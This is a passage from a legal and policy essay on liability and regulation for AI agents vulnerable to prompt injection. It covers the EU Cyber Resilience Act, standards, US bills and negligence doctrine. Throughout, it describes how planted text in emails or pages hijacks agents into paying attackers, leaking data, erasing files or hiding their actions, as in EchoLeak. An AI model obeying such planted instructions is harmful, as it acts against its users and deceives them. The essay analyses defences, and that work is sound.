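The Act also bars manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, a requirement that could go much further than these. The definitions, which cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* reproduces, are broad. A vulnerability is any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. The Act does not define "known".

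Taken literally, these words describe every agent that reads untrusted data, because current models are susceptible to planted instructions. EchoLeak showed that an outsider could exploit this in a product in ordinary use, and David C describes prompt injection as a class of application vulnerability. On this reading, nobody could lawfully sell such an agent, even with isolation, because the model inside would still be susceptible. Legislators are unlikely to have banned a whole category of software without mentioning it.

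The definition suggests a narrower reading because it concerns weaknesses of the product, not of each component. If ordinary code prevents a manipulated model from doing harm, the model's susceptibility to manipulation may not be an exploitable weakness of the product. An agent without that code would have a weakness that its manufacturer knows about and outsiders can exploit. This is the best argument that a law the EU has already passed requires isolation.

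A manufacturer would answer that an agent has a known vulnerability only when someone has demonstrated a route from planted text to harm. SQL injection is a well-known type of attack, but a particular website has a known vulnerability only when someone has found a form through which the attack works. By this logic, Copilot had a known vulnerability from the day Aim Labs reported EchoLeak until Microsoft fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can remove SQL injection from a form, whereas a model stays susceptible to planted text after each particular attack stops working.

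Regulators seem more likely to accept the manufacturer's reading, because it gives inspectors something definite to look for and does not put every agent's legality in doubt. A firm would then have to fix EchoLeak before selling more copies, but would not have to redesign its assistant so that the next such attack would fail.

### Which agents the Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software, including a coding agent that a programmer installs. It also covers remote data processing that the manufacturer designed or took responsibility for, if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If a firm sells a phone app whose agent runs on the firm's own servers, the Act covers both the app and the servers' part in the agent's work.

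Nannini and colleagues think the Act may not cover a purely web-based service unless the provider builds it into software it distributes or into connected hardware. The recitals are consistent with this reading, since they exclude websites that do not support a product's functions. One firm could therefore offer the same agent, with the same access to a user's email, in a covered app and on an uncovered website. This is a serious gap for an isolation rule, because the danger depends on what the agent can read and do, which is the same in both cases.

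A similar problem arises when an agent developer rents a model from another company. The developer did not design the model and may not be responsible for how the supplier runs it, so the model may not count as part of the developer's remote data processing. This affects isolation less than it would affect model-level defences, because the developer writes the code that connects the model to tools. A duty on the developer would therefore bind the firm that can change the architecture.

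Open-source software is covered only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free. A volunteer who publishes an agent framework without making money from it has no duties as a manufacturer. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use is a "steward" and has lighter duties. A company that builds a commercial agent on the volunteer's framework must make the finished product comply.

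Regulation is harder to apply to users who assemble their own agents. Someone who combines tools through the Model Context Protocol sells nothing, so the combination has no manufacturer. Each toolmaker must consider reasonably foreseeable uses, including foreseeable technical interactions. The maker of a file reader can foresee that people will connect it to an agent that browses the web, but one toolmaker cannot separate parts of a system it does not control.

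Some agents are subject to both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk agent that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the AI Act if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Of the two laws, only the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for agents that are not high-risk. That Act regulates security against attackers, so it does not cover harm that an agent causes by its own mistakes.

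Data protection law fills part of the gap for hosted agents, since it applies to personal data however a firm delivers its service. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents that, as Nannini and colleagues describe it, adopts a "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The rule is based on Meta's version of Willison's test for data theft. It is only guidance, and the authority holds the deploying organisation responsible, though that organisation often cannot change the agent's architecture. Still, it shows a regulator turning an engineer's rule of thumb into a condition for lawful use.

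### Whether a standard can supply the design

An opponent of an isolation rule can accept all this and still object that neither EU law specifies a design. One inspector may read "appropriate" security as requiring isolation, while another may accept a good filter. Firms trying to comply therefore cannot tell what to build, and an unwilling firm can defend almost any design.

Supporters can reasonably reply that EU product law leaves such details to harmonised standards. Legislators set a general requirement, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn it into technical specifications. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A firm may choose another design but must then show that the design complies. If a standard described isolation for agents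 with access to sensitive data and powerful tools, most developers would have a strong reason to adopt it, and the law could stay general enough to allow better designs later.

The relevant standard for Article 15(5) of the AI Act, *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. It is dated May 2026 and comes from CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, set 15 July as the deadline for public comments. By October, only one standard for high-risk AI had been published, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that this standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It covers how providers manage quality, not how they secure agents.

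The draft does recognise indirect prompt injection, which it defines as an attack that embeds instructions in data that an AI system later processes. But its structure follows the attacks that Article 15(5) lists. Data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each get separate provisions on prevention, detection, response and control, while threats to generative AI, including language models, share one clause of about a page. No heading refers to tools or privileges, although Nannini and colleagues had argued from the law's wording that a standard for tool-using agents must address privileges in the architecture.

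The draft's general principles would also make a strict design rule difficult. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that covers everything from image recognition to chatbots, but it would let the provider of a coding agent argue that isolation removes too much of what the agent needs to read.

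AI standards and conventional cybersecurity standards could also both omit isolation, because each committee could reasonably expect the other to cover it. The AI draft covers weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, but architectural isolation uses conventional tools, such as access controls, against a weakness specific to AI.

There may not be time to correct this in the first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure that lets some delayed AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, a request made this summer for a clause on isolation would have no effect until the second edition.

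Standards under the Cyber Resilience Act may offer a better opportunity. Nannini and colleagues note that ETSI, another European standards body, is drafting standards for particular kinds of product, including browsers. A browser with a built-in agent constantly reads untrusted pages and often has access to the user's logged-in accounts, so a committee could write an isolation requirement for browsers without having to define one for every agent. The Act also classes browsers as "important" products, so their manufacturers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply a harmonised standard or a recognised equivalent. Manufacturers of most other software can assess their own products.

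If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can, under certain conditions, write common specifications itself, with a similar legal effect. The reply to the objection therefore works in principle, but so far it only describes what standards could do. Relying on standards also weakens democratic control. If isolation became the expected design for agents across Europe, a technical committee would have made much of that decision, and DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft of the committee's document.

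### Registration and a duty of care in the Warner bill

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, takes a different approach and would require providers to register before their agents can use certain online platforms. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee. It is largely a competition measure. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), would give consumers a right to use an agent of their choice on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers, and would require those platforms to provide an interface for it.

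The draft would require an agent's provider to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could allow registration through self-attestation. The FTC or a recognised certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft does not require this evaluation before the agent gains access, so an agent could apparently handle purchases for months before anyone examined it. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office says registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, and cites the app that Cambridge Analytica used. Screening out dishonest providers is sensible, but prompt injection can make an honest provider's agent act for an attacker.

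The draft's duties address the problem more directly. An agent must reasonably safeguard user data, must not act against the user's directions, and must show the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. A hijacked agent acts against its user's directions, so the draft appears to set a strict performance rule. The provider has a milder duty to take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, and the draft attributes the agents' violations to the provider when they form a pattern. A provider that suffered one successful attack could argue that its filters were reasonable.

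A certification body could still require isolation, much as a European harmonised standard could. Under the draft, the FTC could recognise independent bodies that publish technical practices for agents and assess providers against them. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the provider meets its duties. But the draft allows several bodies with different standards, so a provider could choose the least demanding. The FTC could not recognise a body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or large platform, but the rule does not exclude one that the industry funds collectively.

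Platforms could also impose the requirement. The draft would require them to set security standards for agents where reasonably necessary to address a threat, and to file those standards publicly with the FTC. A bank could then refuse agents that let the same model read strangers' messages and order payments. Because a bank could also use such a standard to keep out agents that compete with its own, the draft would let a rejected provider appeal to the FTC.

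Few of the incidents that prompted this debate would fall under the bill. It would not cover an office assistant that searches an employer's files, unless the assistant also acted for a user on a large platform. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act on a site as the user, even though these agents read untrusted pages. The firm also notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when planted text makes an agent act without authorisation, and that compulsory access might give attackers more ways into a platform.

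The draft focuses more than the Cyber Resilience Act on an agent's loyalty to its user and less on how the provider should build the agent. In a negligence case, a court would ask something close to whether an ordinarily prudent provider would let one model read a stranger's message and spend the user's money. Under the draft, the FTC and the certifiers would consider that question first.

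## The case for leaving it to negligence law

When someone suffers a loss and sues, courts can already ask under negligence law whether a prudent provider would have built the agent differently.

In autumn 2026 senior figures around the US government favoured this route. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The following week he called the Hugging Face break-in the responsibility of OpenAI's management (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the President's council on science and technology, wrote that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. He rejected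 an approval process that would supersede that liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, says both men believe existing liability law works better than new rules.

Both men were answering AI companies that had asked for legal relief while they slowed development, not discussing prompt injection. A government can also refuse to exempt firms from liability and still regulate them. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but objects that this is no argument against regulation. The administration has not relied on lawsuits alone, since in October its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

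There is good reason to think that courts would do better than regulators, because they decide case by case. A legislature that required isolation in 2026 would have to write one rule for invoice collectors, coding agents and products that nobody has invented yet. A court looks at one product, one attack and the precautions available at the time. It could find the maker of an invoice collector careless for omitting a cheap separation, and excuse the maker of a coding agent that isolation would have made nearly useless. As isolation gets cheaper, later courts can expect more of developers without waiting for anyone to amend a law. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method that fits this approach, in which courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took.

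### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose a small company uses an agent that reads its suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. A stranger emails an invoice with hidden instructions, the agent sends $4,000 to the stranger's account, and the bank cannot recover the money. The developer had trained the model to ignore hidden instructions and added a filter, but no code limited whom the agent could pay. To win a negligence case in an American court, the company would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

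Duty means that the developer owed the company reasonable care. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Mukherjee and Chang cite, places this duty on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. If a hijacked agent unlocked a warehouse and thieves injured a guard, duty would be fairly easy to establish. It is harder to establish here because the company has lost only money.

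Breach means that the developer fell below the standard of care. Most of the argument over isolation would be about breach, because the developer took some precautions and the company has to show that they were not enough.

To prove causation, the company must show that it would have kept its money if the developer had taken proper care. It has to name a particular precaution and show that it would have worked against this attack. Showing that the agent lacked isolation is not enough, because some isolated designs would have failed too. An agent with a fixed plan to read the invoice and pay it would still have taken the account number from the stranger's email, but a design that let the agent pay only saved suppliers would have stopped the payment. The company must also show that its loss was a foreseeable kind of harm, and the attacker's part in the events bears on that question.

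Damage means an actual loss. The company has suffered one, but a job applicant whose medical details leaked from an employer's mailbox may not have. American courts disagree about whether exposure of personal data counts as damage when no fraud or other consequence has followed.

### The tugs without radios

The developer's most natural defence is that hardly anyone in the industry isolates agents. An American appeals court rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs had taken shelter. The *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* had no working radio receivers, and few tug owners supplied receivers at the time.

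The court still held the tugs' owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what prudence requires. The case formally concerned the tugs' seaworthiness under maritime law, but American courts have applied its reasoning to negligence in general.

After the decision, following common practice is not a complete defence for the developer, but that does not show that isolation is necessary. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and a jury may hesitate to call a firm careless for building agents as its competitors do. The comparison with radio is also imperfect, because a receiver was cheap and reliable and did not stop a tug from towing barges, whereas isolation can prevent an agent from doing part of its job. The comparison fits the invoice agent's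 developer better than a coding agent's developer, since suppliers' account details rarely change and a limit on payees would inconvenience users little.

### Weighing the precaution against the loss

Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand described how to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. A barge, the *Anna C*, had broken loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew handled its mooring lines badly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save it. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault for leaving it unattended.

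Under Hand's test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the size of the loss. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so the court thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours.

The test might apply to isolation as follows, using invented figures. A developer has 50,000 users, each with a 0.2% chance per year of losing $4,000 to a hijacked agent. That makes an average of 100 losses a year, worth $400,000. Isolation would prevent 80% of them, worth $320,000. It would cost $150,000 a year in engineering and make the agent less useful, so the result depends on how much that lost usefulness is worth to each user.

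| Yearly figures (invented) | If lost usefulness costs $3 a user | If lost usefulness costs $4 a user |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Lost usefulness for 50,000 users | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost of isolation | $300,000 | $350,000 |
| Losses that isolation prevents | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Does reasonable care require isolation? | Yes | No |

The benefit side includes only the losses that isolation prevents. Counting the full $400,000 would wrongly make isolation look worthwhile in the second case.

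Isolation is worth having only if the lost usefulness costs less than $3.40 a user, and a small error in another estimate can move that threshold a long way. If the yearly chance of a loss is 0.1% instead of 0.2%, isolation prevents only $160,000 of losses and the threshold falls to 20 cents. Nobody has good figures for how often hijacked agents cause losses, so expert witnesses for the two sides could reasonably reach opposite results. American juries seldom do this arithmetic anyway. The judge asks them what a reasonable developer would have done, and the lawyers argue about costs and risks in general terms.

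The test also treats developers of different sizes differently. A developer with 5,000 users and the same engineering cost would prevent only $32,000 of losses by using isolation, so it could reasonably leave isolation out even though each user faces the same danger. But if a ready-made toolkit cut the engineering cost to $20,000, isolation would be worthwhile for the small developer too, provided the lost usefulness cost less than $2.40 a user. Negligence law can thus raise the standard as practice improves. Microsoft has put FIDES in its agent toolkit, which may eventually affect what courts expect of other firms, even those unaware of FIDES.

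A cheaper precaution can also make isolation unnecessary. Suppose the larger developer asks users to approve every payment to a new account, and this prevents half of the losses. The remaining $200,000 of losses is less than isolation would cost, even in the cheaper case. Negligence law would then require the approval step but not isolation. Supporters can count this as an advantage, because a rule requiring every developer to isolate its agents would make this one pay for isolation, either on top of the approval step or in place of it.

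### A checklist for courts

This flexibility leaves developers with little guidance before a lawsuit. To make the standard more definite, *Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which a developer takes reasonable care if the agent's architecture and interface enforce four commitments.

1. Before a high-risk action, such as a large payment or anything irreversible, the agent describes what it is about to do and obtains the user's approval.
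2. When it gives advice that someone may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During a long task it checks periodically that it is still pursuing what the user asked for. An outside program might do the checking, or the agent's permissions might expire and need renewal.
4. The firm that controls the agent's records keeps tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

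In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the goal but not the method. The blame should therefore fall mainly on whoever let the agent make such a commitment without asking. If the user had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

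The same approval step might have protected the company in the invoice example. Logs would also help the company, which has to prove that the stranger's email caused the payment, because the developer or its customer may hold the only record. Yao would let a court draw conclusions against a firm whose logs are missing or incomplete. This is a practical response to prompt injection, since planted text can tell the agent to hide what it did, as the EchoLeak email did.

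Yao mentions sandboxing and limited permissions but does not require developers to keep untrusted data away from powerful tools. An approval step designed for payments and other high-risk actions would probably not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot only answered a question. A court could add isolation to the precautions it expects for agents that read strangers' messages, but it would then have to decide which designs count as isolation.

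A fixed list also gives up some of what made negligence law attractive. The more closely courts follow it, the more it resembles a design rule written by judges instead of legislators. Yao limits this effect by asking for checks in proportion to the risk, and acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard against court decisions or user behaviour. Users may get used to approving requests, and an agent would then count as careful under the list even though its main safeguard no longer works.

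### The attacker's part

A developer can argue that the stranger who planted the text caused the loss. American courts sometimes hold that a later crime breaks the chain between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. They generally do not when the defendant's conduct was careless because such a crime was likely to follow. For example, a hotel that gives a guest's room key to a stranger, who then steals the guest's jewellery, cannot escape liability by blaming the thief.

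Yao points out that a developer often cannot foresee the exact steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that it is enough to foresee the general kind of failure. This reply seems strong for prompt injection, because security agencies and developers have publicly warned that strangers will plant instructions, which is the risk isolation guards against. Yao accepts that foreseeing the general kind of failure helps to establish a duty of care, but says that it does not settle how to divide the fault among developer, deployer and user.

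Negligence law can divide responsibility. In most American states, a jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, so the company in the invoice example might recover less if it had switched off a warning. When several firms build and configure an agent together, this works better than a regulation that places the whole duty on one of them. A California law, AB 316, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously.

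### Financial loss, contracts and the CrowdStrike outage

A larger obstacle is the economic loss rule. American courts generally do not let people recover financial losses in negligence if nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Most losses from hijacked agents are likely to be financial. The rule exists partly because firms can allocate financial risks by contract, and partly because one mistake can cost huge numbers of people money, so a defendant could face claims without any clear limit.

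The rule has exceptions, which vary by state. A court may allow the claim if the developer owed a duty independent of the contract or had a special relationship with the victim. If a hijacked agent deletes files, some courts treat the loss as property damage and others do not. A customer can sue for breach of contract instead, but developers' contracts often disclaim responsibility or cap damages. Courts in many states refuse to enforce such terms when the developer was grossly negligent, which is a much more serious failure of care than ordinary negligence. The terms also do not bind people who never agreed to them.

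Delta Air Lines' suit against the security firm CrowdStrike tests several of these points, though it does not involve AI agents. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta sued in Georgia that October. According to NBC Philadelphia, CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the economic loss rule barred Delta's tort claims and that Delta was trying to avoid its contract's cap on damages.

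On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of Delta's case against CrowdStrike continue, including the claim of gross negligence. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. She found this sufficient under the "indulgent standards" that apply at such an early stage, but did not decide whether the allegation was true (AirlineGeeks, *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*).

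News reports disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasised that Delta could pursue much of its suit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised what Delta had lost. According to Transportation Today, Judge Ellerbe dismissed the product liability claim and was not persuaded by Delta's arguments against the economic loss rule. Transportation Today also read the ruling as suggesting that the contract would cap any damages, and the cap could be in the single-digit millions, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If so, Delta could prove gross negligence and still recover only a small part of its loss.

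The case was still far from a verdict in March 2026, twenty months after the outage. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to CrowdStrike's annual report filed that month, describes discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, as ongoing. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computers and its refusal of help, an argument that could reduce any damages Delta wins.

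Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, also sued it for negligence. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025 because the federal airline deregulation law overrides state-law claims about airline services. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May without giving reasons. The obstacle was specific to airlines, so the decision is little guide to whether a stranger harmed by someone else's AI agent could recover damages.

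The Delta case is only modestly encouraging for the company that lost $4,000. It shows that a software customer can get a claim of gross negligence past the first stage, at least in Georgia. But Delta could point to one simple test that CrowdStrike had allegedly skipped. A developer that let an agent pay anyone at a stranger's request, with no limit or approval step, might look similarly careless. Gross negligence would be much harder to show if the developer had installed an approval step but not a system like CaMeL, which experts still debate. Ordinary negligence would be easier to prove, but the contract might then limit the damages.

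A third party, such as a supplier that loses business because a customer's hijacked agent leaked the supplier's prices, never accepted the developer's disclaimer. But it has no contract with the developer, so it has to rely on negligence, and the economic loss rule may defeat its claim.

### Whether judges can assess an architecture

Courts can rely on expert witnesses, as they do in cases about aircraft and surgery, even though few judges or jurors could tell CaMeL from a dual-model design. They need to decide only whether one precaution was reasonable in one product. Yao argues that the proposed standard makes this easier, because an expert can check for approval steps and logs by examining the code, the records and the interface, while judging whether an AI system's outputs were reasonable may require expertise in machine learning.

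This reply works better for an approval step than for isolation. An agent can have two separate models and still let untrusted text through, as the demonstration shopping agent did. An expert would have to trace every route the data could take, which is possible but would cost far more than $4,000.

Negligence law gives developers less incentive to take care when each victim's loss is small, because fewer victims are likely to sue. In the invented example with lost usefulness at $3 a user, isolation costs $300,000 and prevents $320,000 of losses, so reasonable care requires it. But if only one victim in ten sued successfully, isolation would save the developer about $32,000 in damages, excluding legal fees. The developer would do better financially to leave isolation out and pay the damages. Victims could combine their claims in a class action, but many consumer contracts require each customer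 to go to arbitration alone.

The same problem slows the improvement in standards that supporters expect. Courts can raise the standard of care only in cases that reach them, and a firm that fears an unfavourable decision can settle first.

### Harm without a careless party

Some victims would have nobody to sue even if courts worked perfectly. According to Stanciuc's summary, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents might do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The law does not treat an agent as a person, so a victim cannot sue it. The user may have given it an ordinary, lawful task, and the developer may have taken reasonable care. Many crimes also require intent, which a prosecutor may be unable to prove for any human involved.

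Prompt injection is an imperfect example, because whoever planted the text intended harm. But if nobody can identify that person, the victim is in much the same position. In the invented example, if isolation loses $4 of usefulness a user and no cheaper precaution is available, the developer may leave it out without being negligent, and victims bear the whole $400,000 a year. If the loss is $3 a user, a careful developer isolates its agent, and the victims of the attacks that still succeed bear $80,000.

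A defender of negligence law can reply that the law should work this way, because the developer has taken every precaution worth taking and users have chosen a more useful agent despite a known kind of risk. That is a reasonable answer to the company whose agent paid a false invoice, but a poor one to the job applicant, who never chose to use the agent.

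## The case for new liability statutes

Legislators could give that applicant a remedy. A statute can let people sue over purely financial losses, stop developers from capping damages by contract, and make developers pay even when they took reasonable care. LawAI, a research institute, told senators that a statute can also settle questions that courts may be slow to reach. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents show how careful a company must be with its agents, or whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay for harm.

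Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common claim that AI agents' unpredictability defeats the ordinary rules of causation. The invoice example also partly supports the view that AI agents don't need special treatment. The company that lost $4,000 would struggle mainly because of the economic loss rule and its contract, and both protected software makers long before AI agents existed.

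### Why software makers have mostly escaped liability

In 2002 the US National Research Council suggested that legislators consider exposing software vendors to more liability for security breaches. Little changed. Vendors' licences disclaim warranties and cap damages, and the economic loss rule blocks many of the remaining claims. Strict liability applies to products, and American courts traditionally treated software as a service, according to Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers. That treatment has begun to change. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

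Leniency toward software vendors was defensible because any large program contains errors, and a single error can affect millions of customers, so full liability might have bankrupted careful firms. But vendors can inspect and repair their code, which customers usually cannot do.

The Biden administration gave more weight to vendors' control over their software. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set higher standards of care for software in high-risk settings. It also proposed a safe harbour that would protect firms from liability if they develop and maintain their software securely, on the grounds that even the best security programmes miss some vulnerabilities. Congress has not passed such a law. Ohio has had a narrower safe harbour since 2018, which gives businesses with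 a recognised type of security programme a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

In January 2024 Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at Berkeley, published a more detailed scheme in *Lawfare*. A statute would set a floor by listing specific flaws that no product should contain, such as a password written into the code. A vendor would be liable for those flaws however careful it had been. For poor design choices too varied to list, courts would apply the defective design analysis from product liability law. A vendor that followed robust development practices would have a safe harbour for hard-to-detect flaws not on the list.

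Isolation seems a poor choice for a legal minimum. Banning permanent passwords takes away nothing useful, but strict isolation would take away documentation that a coding agent needs. A narrower statute might work, such as one that makes a developer liable if its agent can send money or private files to a destination that appears only in a stranger's text, without a check by ordinary code or by the user. The developer could comply by using a list of saved payees, a system like CaMeL or something simpler.

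Isolation could instead be a condition of the safe harbour, which would reward developers who adopt it without compelling them to. But Dempsey's safe harbour excuses flaws that a careful firm could overlook, and every serious developer knows that planted text can fool a model. A firm might also claim protection for a design that isolates very little, such as the demonstration shopping agent's. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes policies that offer immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. An audit might expose sham isolation, but victims of attacks that still succeeded would lose their claims.

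For most agents, then, isolation fits best between the floor and the safe harbour, where a court compares the product with a safer design.

### The test of a reasonable alternative design

Many American courts consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states ask, additionally or instead, whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Restatement, which sets out the alternative-design test, does not require the victim to build a prototype. An expert can instead explain what the manufacturer could have done.

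The company whose agent paid the false invoice could propose letting the agent pay only saved suppliers. This change would probably meet the test because it is inexpensive, would have stopped the payment, and still lets the agent do its job.

The customer of a hijacked coding agent would have more difficulty, because a court could reasonably find that an agent restricted to a list of function names is a different and much less useful product. The customer might do better to propose a sandbox that blocks connections to unknown servers. An alternative design does not have to be the most secure one available, so a victim has little reason to propose more isolation than was needed to stop the attack.

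EchoLeak falls between these cases. An employer could have proposed keeping outside email away from internal files, though answers would then miss some information. Microsoft reportedly added such an option, but American rules of evidence generally bar a victim from using a later repair to prove that the original design was defective. The victim may use the repair to show that the alternative was feasible if the manufacturer disputes that.

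CaMeL could also serve as an alternative design, even though it began as research. The victim would have to show that it suited the product, including the policies and user approvals it would have required. Microsoft's release of FIDES in a developer toolkit makes a similar argument easier, because a manufacturer can no longer say that tracking untrusted data is only an experiment.

This comparison of costs and benefits is close to Judge Hand's negligence test, so calling an agent a product would not by itself change cases about isolation much. The economic loss rule also applies to product liability. For hijacked agents, the kinds of loss a statute covers may matter more than how it defines a defect.

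### The EU Product Liability Directive

Member states must put the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The directive therefore covers purely web-based agents, which the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover. It exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied in the course of business.

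The victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. A better product on the market does not by itself make another one defective, so a victim cannot prove a defect simply by pointing to a competitor's isolated agent.

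Several provisions make the defect easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The Cyber Resilience Act appears to contain requirements of this kind, such as protecting data from manipulation, but its main duties start a year after the directive's deadline. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. That could spare a consumer from paying an expert to trace every route through an agent. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

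A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability for a defective product by blaming an attacker. The recitals mention a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. This settles a question that parties would have to litigate in American courts, although the manufacturer may still deny that its agent was defective.

Suppose a consumer asks an agent to sort her personal email, and hidden text in a stranger's message makes the agent erase ten years of family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of personal data, so she could claim the cost of recovering the files. If she has a free backup, she probably has no loss to claim. Whether she receives anything for sentimental value depends on national law. The directive excludes any files she used for freelance work, even if she also used them personally.

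A woman whose email-sorting agent erased her photographs at a stranger's request has a good argument that the agent was defective, since people can expect an email sorter not to do this. She can make that argument without mentioning isolation. The developer could have avoided the loss either by isolating the agent or by never giving it access to her photographs. The directive makes the developer pay for the erasure and lets it decide how to prevent another.

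A company whose hijacked agent sends its trade secrets to a competitor would receive nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and a leak does not destroy or corrupt the data. The directive also excludes files used for business, even if the agent had erased them. The company would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

The directive also excludes individuals' claims for pure economic loss or for a breach of privacy alone, so it would probably not help a consumer whose agent paid a false invoice, or the applicant whose medical details leaked. The applicant may have a separate claim under EU data protection law. The directive therefore gives developers a reason to stop agents from erasing consumers' files, but little reason to prevent the theft of company data that EchoLeak made possible.

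### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would cover more kinds of loss because its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. Durbin presented the bill as a way to protect children from chatbots (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*), but its text applies to AI systems in general.

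The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. To prove careless design, the victim would have to identify a reasonable alternative design, unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". That exception might cover an agent that pays anyone named in a stranger's email, without limit or approval.

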